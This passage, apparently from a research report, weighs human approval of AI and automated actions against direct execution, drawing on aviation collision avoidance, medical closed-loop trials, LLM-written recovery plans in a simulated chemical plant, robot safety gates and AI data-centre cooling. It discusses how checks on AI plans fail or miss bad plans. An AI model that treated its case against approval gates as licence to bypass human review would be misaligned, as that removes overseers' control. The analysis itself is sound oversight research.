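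The radar data are good evidence of how often pilots comply but weak evidence of how much safer compliance makes them. Among close encounters with an instruction to descend, aircraft that complied by the strict measure passed 407 feet apart vertically on average, compared with 295 feet when the response was too weak and 60 feet when it was in the opposite direction, but there were only 18 such cases. For one kind of level-off instruction, aircraft with "opposite" responses passed further apart than those that complied. Michalski and Drozdowski warn against reading much into that result, because the closest point can come long after the advisory.

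### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

Airbus has offered a form of direct execution for this task for years. It linked TCAS to the autopilot because, it says, crews sometimes respond too weakly or too strongly. If the autopilot is on, it flies the advisory while the crew monitors; otherwise, the display guides the pilot through the same manoeuvre by hand. According to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* (2022), the manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and the autopilot usually adds a margin of 200 feet a minute to help the crew monitor it. All A350s and A380s have the function, as did about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft in September 2021.

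A fleet with both arrangements would allow a fairly good field comparison. Michalski and Drozdowski found no significant differences in compliance between aircraft types, but they grouped aircraft by family, and an A320 group includes aircraft both with and without the function. So the best available comparison is a simulation.

*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, completed in 2011 for the European air traffic research programme SESAR, compared manual and automatic responses in the same kinds of encounter. It measured the risk ratio, which is the collision risk with TCAS divided by the collision risk without it. A ratio of 0% means the system prevents every collision, and 100% means it makes no difference. The table shows results when every aircraft with TCAS has the automatic function and manoeuvres at a quarter of a g.

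| Response to advisories | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Typical pilots by hand, some of whom don't respond | 33.2% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, everyone complies | 12.5% |
| Autopilot after 4 seconds, non-responders still opt out | 30.9% |
| Autopilot after 7 seconds, everyone complies | 22.9% |
| Autopilot after 7 seconds, non-responders still opt out | 38.6% |

With a four-second delay and full compliance, automatic responses cut the remaining risk by 62%. But nearly nine-tenths of that improvement disappears if the crews who previously ignored advisories also refuse the automatic manoeuvre. Precise flying helps a little, but SESAR attributes most of the gain to following advisories that crews would otherwise have ignored. This fits the earlier finding that approval steps often fail while the system is waiting for an answer.

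The seven-second rows show that direct execution can also do worse than people. The autopilot's delay applies to every change of instruction, so a slow autopilot is late again when the system strengthens or reverses its advice. SESAR recommends a delay of no more than four seconds. SKYbrary gives a range for real Airbus autopilots that extends to five seconds, and at that delay the simulated benefit becomes doubtful if crews opt out.

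This is the closest study in aviation to a fair comparison, because the advisories and encounters are the same in every row. It has two main weaknesses. SESAR assumed full compliance rather than observing it, and the simulated pilots ignored a fixed 30% of advisories below about 5,000 feet and 10% above, apparently whether or not the advice was good. A real pilot might ignore an advisory because the other aircraft is in plain sight and no threat, so the simulation can measure the harm from non-response but hardly the benefit of good judgement.

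Ignoring an advisory doesn't always bring aircraft closer together. In one simulated encounter, two aircraft passed 1,000 feet apart when one crew ignored its advisories, and 850 feet apart with automatic responses. But when one crew ignored its advisories, the other had to follow a climb, a stronger climb and then a reversal, because the software kept adapting to the uncooperative aircraft. One crew's refusal can therefore make the other crew's job harder, an effect that an experiment on a single operator would not show.

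### Pulling up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g without waiting for the pilot to act, though the pilot can override it.

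The system is designed to act at the last instant. The paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. Fighter pilots dive at the ground as part of their work, and an unwanted pull-up could itself be dangerous. Nuisance activations would also make pilots stop trusting the system or switch it off. The designers used a pilot-triggered version of the recovery to determine what counts as a nuisance.

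An approval gate would be unsuitable here because it would increase the number of false alarms, even with the same prediction software. As a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres a second loses about 140 metres of height every second. Levelling off with a 5 g pull takes about 290 metres, ignoring the time needed to roll upright. If the pilot had three seconds to approve the manoeuvre, the system would have to request approval at about 710 metres instead. At that height a pilot on a practice attack may be diving deliberately, so many more of the requests would be unnecessary.

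The F-16's earlier system only warned the pilot. One former pilot, writing for Fighter Sweep, recalls that it worked but usually warned late, and that it produced nuisance alarms and false calls to pull up. The more basic problem is that hard turns in a fighter can make pilots black out, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. Lockheed Martin describes a student in Arizona who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The aircraft began to recover by itself, and the student then came round and helped to pull up.

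Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 and 12, presumably from an earlier count, and states that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths. Both organisations helped develop the system, but the count of saves is still more convincing than such counts usually are. The system waits until almost no other recovery is possible, so a pilot who hadn't reacted by then would probably have hit the ground. The number of saves can't confirm the 98% figure, which is a claim about the system's capability.

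Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in November and December 2014, when the Air Force had just begun fitting the system, and that there were two saves within the first four months. These numbers are too small to compare, and they don't show how a conscious pilot with an approval gate would perform. Lockheed Martin gives no count of unwanted activations, but Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that engineers had adjusted the predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010 to make these less likely and to widen the protection.

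Warnings alone can work well when the crew is able to respond and has time to do so. Ground collisions fell sharply after regulators began requiring ground-proximity warnings in airliners in the 1970s. Airline crews rarely dive at the ground and don't black out in turns, and modern warnings can come tens of seconds ahead. The fighter record supports direct execution where the operator may be unable to respond and waiting is fatal, but it shouldn't be extended to a distillation column whose operators have an hour to act.

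### A shock with or without a button

Medicine has one small comparison that comes very close to the fair design. An automated external defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm to determine whether to give a shock. In a semi-automatic model, the rescuer must press a button to deliver the shock, which makes the button an approval gate. A fully automatic model delivers the shock after a spoken warning. Both use essentially the same decision software.

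A semi-automatic defibrillator delivers a shock only after the user presses a button, while a fully automatic one delivers it without that step. In 2005, Koen Monsieurs and colleagues compared the two by having untrained nursing students use them on a manikin. The students made fewer safety errors with the fully automatic model. In 2008, Hosmans and colleagues tested untrained members of the public with a bystander present and found that the fully automatic model was no less safe.

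Human approval should be useful when the person knows something the machine doesn't. Here the rescuer can see whether anyone is touching the patient and the device can't, yet the approval button didn't improve safety. One plausible explanation is that an untrained person looking for a button has less attention left for the bystanders. Trained staff might well do better. No lives were at stake in these tests, and the results don't establish whether more real patients would survive.

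### Closed-loop control in hospitals and at home

Larger medical trials test closed-loop control, in which a machine monitors the patient and adjusts the treatment by itself. Ngai Liu and colleagues (2006) compared automatic and manual dosing of the anaesthetic propofol, using a brain-wave index of how deeply the patient was asleep. Erwan L'Her and colleagues (2017) tested automatic oxygen supply for emergency patients with breathing failure. Lia Bally and colleagues (2018) tested automatic insulin delivery on general hospital wards, and Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) tested it in people with type 1 diabetes living at home.

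| Trial | What the machine controlled | Patients | In target, machine | In target, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Depth of anaesthesia | 164 | 89% of the time | 70% |
| L'Her and colleagues | Blood oxygen | 187 | 81% | 51% |
| Bally and colleagues | Glucose, in hospital | 136 | 66% | 42% |
| Brown and colleagues | Glucose, at home | 168 | 71% | 59% |

The machines kept the measurement in range for longer in every trial, probably because they can make small adjustments every few minutes or seconds, which a nurse with other patients can't do. Automation can also save work. In 2014, Claire Dussaussoy and colleagues found that automatic dosing of an anaesthetic and a painkiller reduced the anaesthetist's workload during chest and vascular surgery.

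The trials showed little sign of serious harm, but they were too small to rule out rare harms. Bally's trial had no cases of severe low blood sugar in either group. In Brown's trial, one person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, after a fault in the tubing that delivers the insulin. Neither better software nor a person approving each dose would have prevented that.

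None of the four trials tested approval. In each, people in the comparison group made decisions without the machine's commands, so the trials show that the controller did the task better than the usual arrangement. Approving adjustments every few minutes would be unworkable for anyone caring for more than one patient. Not all of the machines did the whole job, either. Users of the system in Brown's trial still had to enter their meals, because the software can't detect that someone is about to eat.

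### When clinicians confirm the advice

Several trials included a group in which clinicians saw an algorithm's recommendation and decided whether to carry it out. In 1999, Thomas East and colleagues reported on 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten hospitals. In one group, a computer generated ventilator instructions, which the staff could decline. In the other, the staff managed the ventilator without the computer's instructions. The staff followed the great majority of the instructions. Patients in the computer group had less organ dysfunction and less damage from overstretched lungs but were not significantly more likely to survive.

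In a 2017 trial of 1,550 intensive care patients, Jasperina Dubois and colleagues found that nurses who followed insulin advice from software called LOGIC-Insulin controlled glucose better than nurses who used their own judgement. Software advice with human approval can therefore work better than human judgement alone. But the trial didn't include a group in which the software set the pump directly, so it can't show whether the nurses' approval improved glucose control, made no difference or made it worse.

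Clinicians may also fail to act on good advice. Two trials published in 2020 tested software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery and leaves the treatment to the anaesthetist. Marije Wijnberge and colleagues, with 68 patients, found much less low blood pressure with the software. Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues, with 214, found no difference. Clinicians in the larger trial gave no treatment after about half of the alerts, so the null result does not show that the predictions were useless. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that the warnings came too late, the treatment instructions were too complicated, or clinicians ignored the alerts.

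A 2021 trial by Alexandre Joosten and colleagues combined direct execution with human approval. For 19 of 38 surgical patients, a machine controlled a drug that raises blood pressure, while separate software advised the anaesthetist on when to give fluid. These patients spent 1.2% of the operation with low blood pressure, compared with 21.5% for the patients whose anaesthetists managed both by hand. The trial can't separate the effect of the automatic drug from that of the approved fluid. Automating the drug but requiring approval for fluid still seems sensible, because the drug wears off within minutes, while fluid is slower and harder to reverse.

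Sometimes a system includes human approval only because it is new. In 2010, Roman Hovorka and colleagues reported tests of overnight insulin control in children in which a nurse set the pump by hand every 15 minutes, on the algorithm's advice. The children's blood glucose was in the target range for about 60% of the night, compared with 40% on their usual pump settings. The nurse was mainly there to carry out commands that the equipment couldn't yet send by itself, and later systems left the nurse out. The result therefore shouldn't count as a success for human review.

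Adaptive radiotherapy has the opposite limitation, since clinicians approve every plan and there is no group without approval to compare them with.

### Better numbers and better health

Keeping a measurement in range is only useful if it helps the patient, and it often doesn't. The clearest example is a 2023 trial of 9,230 intensive care patients, reported by Jan Gunst and colleagues. In one group, the LOGIC-Insulin software guided nurses in keeping glucose within a narrow, normal range. The other group received insulin only when glucose was very high. Glucose was much lower in the first group, but those patients did not leave intensive care any sooner, and about 10% of patients in both groups died within 90 days.

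Glucose was controlled very well, but the target made no difference. In an earlier trial, NICE-SUGAR (2009), intensive glucose control increased deaths. Human approval of each dose would not have caught this, because every dose was correct for the target. The people who chose the target could have caught the problem, but only through a trial of thousands of patients.

Some automatic systems seem to help patients. In 2006, François Lellouche and colleagues tested a ventilator that gradually reduced its own support and displayed a message when the patient seemed ready to breathe alone. Among 144 patients, the median time to come off the ventilator fell from five days to three. The ventilator's changes were small and reversible, and the staff still made the risky decision of when to remove the breathing tube. But in 2008, Louise Rose and colleagues found no such advantage among 102 patients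 in an Australian unit. The unit's experienced nurses, usually one for each patient, may already have been reducing the support about as fast as was safe.

The two ventilator trials used the same software but reached different conclusions because they compared it with different staff. Likewise, automatic execution has much more to offer a control room with one operator on the night shift than a fully staffed one, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

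### What happens when people and AI decide together

In the 2024 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from a broader set of 106 experiments, which compared people helped by AI with people alone and with AI alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

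The average combines the two opposite results described earlier. People and AI together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, and 0.46 better than people alone when people were better. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In another, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

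A plant owner needs to know how a human-AI combination compares with the AI alone, because the alternative to an approval gate is direct execution. The average of −0.23 instead compares the combination with whichever is better, the human or the AI. If people are better than the AI, a combination that beats the people beats the AI by even more. The meta-analysis therefore gives separate forecasts for weak and strong planners, while the average depends on how many of each kind researchers studied.

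Either forecast may be wrong for control tasks, which differ from most of the experiments in several ways. In most of the experiments, people classified something or made a judgement, often on a screen, with no deadline and no process drifting out of range while they thought. Errors in either direction usually carried the same penalty, whereas a plant may lose $20,000 from one error and far more from another. In many of the studies, people also produced the final answer themselves, so they could replace the AI's suggestion with their own, but a person at an approval gate may only be able to stop it. The studies date from January 2020 to June 2023, before AI systems could write and execute long recovery plans.

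The meta-analysis probably overstates the benefit of approval gates because it leaves out delay, but it could also understate the benefit because it leaves out severe harms. It isn't obvious which omission has the larger effect, and the answer surely differs between a collision warning and a reactor vent.

### Newer tests of the same question

More recent work partly supports this. In a study with 1,298 members of the British public, first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them. This was partly because people left out important details when they described the problem to the model. An approval gate in a plant shouldn't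 have that problem, because the planner gets its data from instruments. But people also failed to pick out the right answer when the model had given it, and judging a model's answers is much closer to the operator's job.

Other researchers have found large gains by combining people and AI without having one review the other. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) merged diagnoses that doctors and language models had made separately for over 2,000 written medical cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. This agrees with the earlier argument that a reviewer adds most when they have independent information. For slow faults, a control room could have the operator and the planner diagnose the problem separately, and the software would ask for a review only if they disagreed. However, this would take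 operator time on every fault, even when the planner is right.

A courtroom experiment in Wisconsin may be the best model for a future trial of human approval. Researchers randomly decided whether a judge would see an algorithm's recommendation when setting conditions for pretrial release. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) worked out how to use such data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone, even though the algorithm never decided a case. They found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and that the algorithm alone, the equivalent of direct execution, would generally have done worse than the judge.

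A control room could use the same approach without letting untested software act by itself, as long as it records every plan and what happened afterwards. However, Wang and Baiocchi note that the method doesn't account for how repeated exposure changes the person's decisions, a gap that matters for approval gates. The original researchers tested whether seeing the algorithm in one case affected the judge's later cases and found no evidence that it did, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

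## What have tests of AI-generated plans in plants and other systems shown?

In a simulated plant, researchers can repeat the same fault while changing only the planner or the check on its plans, which they can't do in a hospital or a courtroom. Vyas and Mercangöz used OperAItor this way, letting language models write recovery plans with and without automated validators and counting how often the plant stopped. Their checks were all software, so evidence about human checks has to come from other tests, most of which involved tasks with much less at stake.

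### Twenty faults and five ways to check a plan

Ten of OperAItor's scenarios have a single fault, such as a failed pump, a leaking reflux drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. The other ten combine two or three faults. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and at the study's assumed prices, the 20 together cost about $399,000 more than running without faults. The fixed charge of $20,000 per stop makes up $360,000 of that, so the savings depend mostly on how many stops the agent prevented.

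Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario to find out when the plant would stop, then scheduled the fault's repair for ten minutes after that. The agent therefore has to keep the plant running until the repair and for at least an hour afterward, but it never has to fix the fault itself, much as in a plant where a repair crew is on its way.

They compared five arrangements:

- No check: the first executable plan goes ahead.
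- Second model: another call to the same language model reviews the plan and the evidence, then accepts or refuses.
- Simulation: a copy of the plant runs forward 30 minutes with the plan and again without it.
- Rules: the plan must cite evidence from the trusted log, name the hazard, stay within the agent's authority and follow the written procedure.
- Rules and simulation: a plan that passes the rules must also do acceptably in a 30-minute simulation.

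The last arrangement measures how close the plant comes to a protective limit. For an upper limit L, a reading s and a normal value n, the margin is

m = (L − s)/(L − n).

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. The check rejects a plan if it would cross a limit, or if its smallest margin is more than 0.2 below the smallest margin without action. For example, the column's normal pressure is 1.0 bar and the limit is 1.35 bar. If the pressure would peak at 1.1 bar without action and 1.2 bar with the plan, the plan lowers the smallest margin from 0.71 to 0.43, so the check rejects it. The check could also reject a good plan that briefly makes things worse.

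The four language models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, are all small by late 2026 standards. All four ran on a schedule where an alarm or a persistent deviation triggered one decision, and only a new top-priority alarm or another failed pump triggered more. GPT-5 nano also ran on a schedule where it could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as the monitor detected a fault. The table shows plant stops out of 20 and savings in thousands of dollars.

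| Model | No check | Second model | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 ($179k) | 11 ($135k) | 5 ($260k) | 5 ($259k) | 6 ($237k) |
| GPT-5 nano, alarm-driven | 7 ($233k) | 6 ($245k) | 7 ($232k) | 5 ($265k) | 7 ($237k) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 ($235k) | 7 ($235k) | 7 ($234k) | 8 ($209k) | 7 ($238k) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 ($235k) | 7 ($235k) | 7 ($234k) | 7 ($235k) | 7 ($238k) |
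| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 ($109k) | 15 ($70k) | 12 ($131k) | 7 ($235k) | 9 ($197k) |

Every combination did better than having no agent. The plant stopped in 43 of 100 runs without a check, and in 46 of 100 with a second model as the check, 38 with simulation, 36 with rules and simulation, and 32 with rules alone. The choice of check mattered most for the weakest model and for the schedule that let the agent keep intervening. It did not change the number of stops with Mistral.

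One reason is that some faults left the planner few good options. Most configurations failed in the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. In a separate analysis, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the single actions they tried could keep the plant within safe limits after a loss of cooling, although a combination might. If the planner has no good plan to offer, a reviewer can't keep the plant running safely, and the best response may be to prepare an orderly shutdown.

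The table also suggests that a human reviewer could add little to a reasonably good planner. On the alarm-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano prevented 11 stops with no check on its plans and 13 when rules checked them. If a person caught the same bad plans as the rules but refused or delayed three of the 13 recoveries, the total would fall to 10, one fewer than with no check.

### Plans that made the fault worse

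In the leaking-drum case described earlier, GPT-5 nano, working without a check, lowered the drum's target level and brought the stop forward by 23 minutes. The drum had no liquid to spare, because it was already losing it at about two-thirds of the condenser's normal refill rate. The plan had some logic, since lowering the target closed the gap between it and the falling level.

With the simulation check, the agent instead cut the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, so the liquid in the drum lasted until the leak ended.

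Giving the models more information didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz retested six failed scenarios with added descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual and details of how the process behaves. In several trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining.

A slow fault in the valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor produced a less obvious failure. GPT-5 nano repeatedly cut production and changed the pressure target, which kept the plant running until the valve was repaired. But the changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, so the reflux drum ran low and the plant stopped. This happened both without a check and when the second model did the checking. A human who approved each change separately could easily make the same mistake, because no single cut in production looks dangerous.

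### When the check did harm

Adding a reviewing model increased the stops from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano on the repeated schedule, and from 13 to 15 for Llama. For GPT-5 nano, the reviewer accepted some plans that led to stops and refused others that might have helped. The same model wrote and reviewed each plan, so it probably made some of the same mistakes in both roles.

The rules increased Qwen's stops from 7 to 8. Adding simulation to the rules made the results worse for GPT-5 nano on both schedules and for Llama, possibly because an extra test can only lead to more rejected plans. The combined arrangement does nothing when it runs out of acceptable plans, while simulation alone can still send the best partial remedy. Differences of one or two stops may also be due to chance, because each combination ran only once per scenario.

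Llama improved the most, dropping from 13 stops to 7 with the rules. Blocking bad plans doesn't fully explain this, because in the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unchecked model did nothing, while with the rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record of evidence and procedures may have guided the model towards a useful command. If so, an operator who only approves or rejects plans wouldn't reproduce the benefit, but requiring the planner to fill in the same record before the operator sees the plan might.

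The reasons for refusal also varied. The rules often rejected a plan because its record was incomplete or cited evidence missing from the log. The simulation check required the plant to be fully restored, and on the repeated schedule it accepted the first proposal in only 3% of decisions. Refusal and approval rates alone therefore don't show whether a check is catching dangerous plans or whether a human is careless.

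### A paused clock and a perfect simulator

The simulated plant was paused during decisions, so slow checks did not worsen the results. Mistral with simulation was the slowest, averaging 405 seconds. The plant has 414 seconds available after the reflux pump fails, so that average would leave 9 seconds for any human review and for the spare pump to take effect, even if an alarm started the planning immediately.

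A faster language model would only partly solve this, because with GPT-5 nano on the alarm-driven schedule, the simulations took about 117 of the 147 minutes that the simulation arrangement spent on decisions. Cost is much less of a constraint, since model fees for all 100 GPT-5 nano runs on that schedule totaled $1.58.

The simulation check also had an unrealistic advantage because it used an exact copy of the plant, including its true current state and every active fault, which no real control room has. Vyas and Mercangöz didn't test a simulator with errors. Some arrangements also differed in how they planned and what they did after a refusal, so the table compares complete systems, not the checks alone. Since nobody reviewed the plans, the results can't show whether a person would have caught the mistake with the drum.

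### Recovery plans for known faults

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, repeated each fault ten times in two simpler simulations, one of a unit that mixes liquids from several tanks and one of a reactor with three control loops. The monitoring software identified the fault for the language models, so the study tested planning but not diagnosis. Each plan was tested in a simulation and the result checked against fixed rules, and a rejected plan went back with an explanation.

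The table shows how many of the ten runs ended with an acceptable plan from the model.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing unit: blockage | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing unit: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: reduced heat transfer | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
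| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

In these scores, a run counted as a failure if the model used up its attempts and a fixed fallback took over, even if the reactor kept operating.

Sending a plan back worked well for some errors. GPT-4o-mini eventually corrected every run that needed correction in three of the mixing faults, but only 44% of such runs with the weakened pump and 33% with the faulty sensor. With the stuck cooling valve, feedback corrected every GPT-4.1-mini run that needed it but none of GPT-4o-mini's. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback fixes temporary errors but can't make up for a model that doesn't understand the fault. An operator who keeps rejecting plans from such a model would mostly lose time.

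When choosing equipment, GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve that was needed, but it switched on extra ones. With the weakened pump, 71 of the 184 items it turned on should have been off. This is a problem for human review because Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. The simulation and rules can test the effect of every command, including those that an operator has no reason to look for.

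The whole process averaged 33 to 41 seconds per run in the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds in the reactor. A single call to a model took only about two to four seconds. Simulation, plant data lookups, validation and repeated attempts took up most of the rest.

The simulation can only test a plan against faults that somebody has already modelled. If the simulator in the drum example couldn't represent a leak, lowering the target level would look harmless because the simulated drum would settle at the new level. The check would approve the wrong plan because neither the plan nor the simulator accounted for the leak. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't simulate truly new faults, and that differences between the model and the plant would also call for a more cautious check.

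### Checks that know when to ask

Automated validators can make the same two errors as human reviewers. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, measured both for robots that follow spoken-style commands. Their system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list a command's hazards, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, refuse it or ask a person for more information. They compared SafeGate with two general language models that could also ask for more information, and with two earlier safety systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that couldn't.

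| System | Unsafe commands authorised, out of 100 | Safe commands blocked or queried, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 |
| SELP | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 |

Gemini let no unsafe command through, but it also held up nearly nine in ten safe ones. In a control room, the operator would then get almost as many requests as with no automated check. SafeGate did much better, although Obi and colleagues created both the benchmark and the first set of hazard descriptions that SafeGate relies on. A hazard outside that set goes to a person if the language model detects it.

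SafeGate did less well at identifying ambiguous commands, for which the correct response was to request clarification. One such command was to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, without specifying what was in the bottle. SafeGate requested clarification for only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. A plant that sends only doubtful plans to its operators would depend on this ability to identify when human input is needed.

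### Google's move to direct control

Google moved from human review of AI recommendations to direct execution in a working industrial system. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced software that recommended how to run the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, and that this arrangement cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%, a figure Google also gives.

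Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that operators had learned useful practices from the software, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without their having to do this. Google then let it control the cooling directly in several data centres.

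The software makes a decision every five minutes from thousands of sensor readings. If an operator spent 90 seconds reviewing each decision, the reviews for a single data centre would take 18 minutes of every hour. The new system replaced operator review with automatic checks. It discards low-confidence actions and compares the rest with safety limits that the operators have set. The local control system then checks the commands against its own limits. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary automatic rules take over.

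Savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later, but this doesn't show that direct control saves more than human review. The software improved as it collected more data. Savings under human review had been higher, though Google had restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings. Gasparik and colleagues don't say how many recommendations the operators had refused, or how many of those refusals were right, so nobody can tell what the data centres lost when the operators stopped reviewing.

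The case is better evidence about workload. When decisions are frequent and people can agree on safe limits in advance, setting those limits may be a better use of operators' time than approving each action. Applying this approach to a reactor fault nobody has seen before would be risky, because the operators may not know which limits matter.

### When people edit and approve an AI's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that varied human involvement among 248 people recruited online. An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some participants could edit the plan before it ran. Some could approve, correct or replace each action during execution. Some could do both, and some could do neither.

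The table shows how often the final result was correct, for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Editing the plan | Approving each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but the three tasks show why the average changed so little. In the currency task, the original plan combined two transactions into one step, so the software always missed one. A few participants fixed this by editing the plan. The trip plan was sound, but the software often chose an unsuitable itinerary during execution, and only people who approved the actions had a chance to correct it. The alarm plan was already right, and editing it mostly introduced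 errors. These results agree with the earlier expected-harm calculation, in which review helps when plans are often bad and hurts when they are usually good.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They had just completed a tutorial on editing and could earn a small bonus for a good plan, which may have encouraged them to look for something to change. The coding-agent users described earlier, by contrast, accepted nearly everything. Reviewers can apparently intervene too much or too little, depending on what they think the task requires.

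The participants' trust in the plans is more worrying. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed, and everyone said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, an average of about 13% distrusted the flawed ones and about 13% distrusted the good ones, so by that measure they couldn't tell the two apart. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because some flawed plans still worked when the software ran them. All the flawed plans also involved riskier tasks, such as payments.

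Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. He et al. suggest adapting the person's involvement to the task instead of setting it in advance.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences in a test of software that carries out scientific research and writes a paper about it. The software worked on the same ten topics with several levels of human involvement. With no involvement, it produced a paper of acceptable quality on two topics. Approval at every stage raised this to five, as did pausing at only three checkpoints. Involvement at six key decisions raised it to seven.

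Choosing the right moments for human input therefore mattered more than having people approve everything, although ten topics is a small sample. People also changed the plans at the six decision points. On one topic, they cut an experiment from 240 combinations to a feasible 60. Letting them only approve or reject at the same six points might have helped much less. The researchers also weren't dealing with a plant emergency, so they could take as long as they needed.

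### What software can check and what it can't

None of these tests asked professional plant operators to review AI-written recovery plans, but they do suggest how to divide the work between software and operators. Software can check that the spare pump is available, that the planner has the authority to start it and that the steps are in the right order. It can also check what the plant model predicts. It can do this for every plan, even late in a night shift when an operator might be tired. These checks cover most of the rows in the review record for the failed pump, so the operator wouldn't have to repeat them.

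However, a rule can only use facts that the plant has recorded, so it would allow a plan to start a spare pump that a fitter has taken apart without logging the work. A false sensor reading can also get into the trusted log and be used as evidence for a bad plan.

Software may also fail to notice that a result is useless. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the research software compared eight ways of testing a statistical model, and all eight returned zero. The automatic check passed these numbers because they matched the experiment's log. In another run on the same topic, a person told the software to check whether the methods gave different results, and the finished paper included a real comparison. The equivalent in a plant might be a plan that clears every alarm by cutting production to almost nothing. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the owner needs that day.

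Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. The recurring gaps they list include inadequate human oversight and too little use of formal verification and monitoring during execution. Better software checks would address only some of these gaps, and a person assigned the remaining questions may not answer them well.

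A human gate placed after an automated validator should therefore be tested on the plans that the validator lets through. Vyas and Mercangöz have published their simulator and the records of every run, and the software can also run with the clock running. A researcher could mix plans that passed the checks but still led to a stop with plans that worked, and give them to experienced operators to review while the simulated drum drains.

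## When do laws and standards require approval, and what exceptions do they allow?

In 2025, California's legislature considered a bill to require human approval of AI actions in state-run infrastructure. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 833 covered AI and other automated decision systems that state agencies use to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, including energy, dams, chemicals, nuclear reactors, transport and water. The July 2025 text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), would have required two main things of a person overseeing the system: monitoring it in real time, and reviewing and approving any plan or action it proposed before execution.

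The bill applied only to state agencies, so a privately owned chemical plant could still have let software start its pumps. The bill also would not have covered Waymo's confirmation requests during the San Francisco blackout.

### How the exception in SB 833 grew

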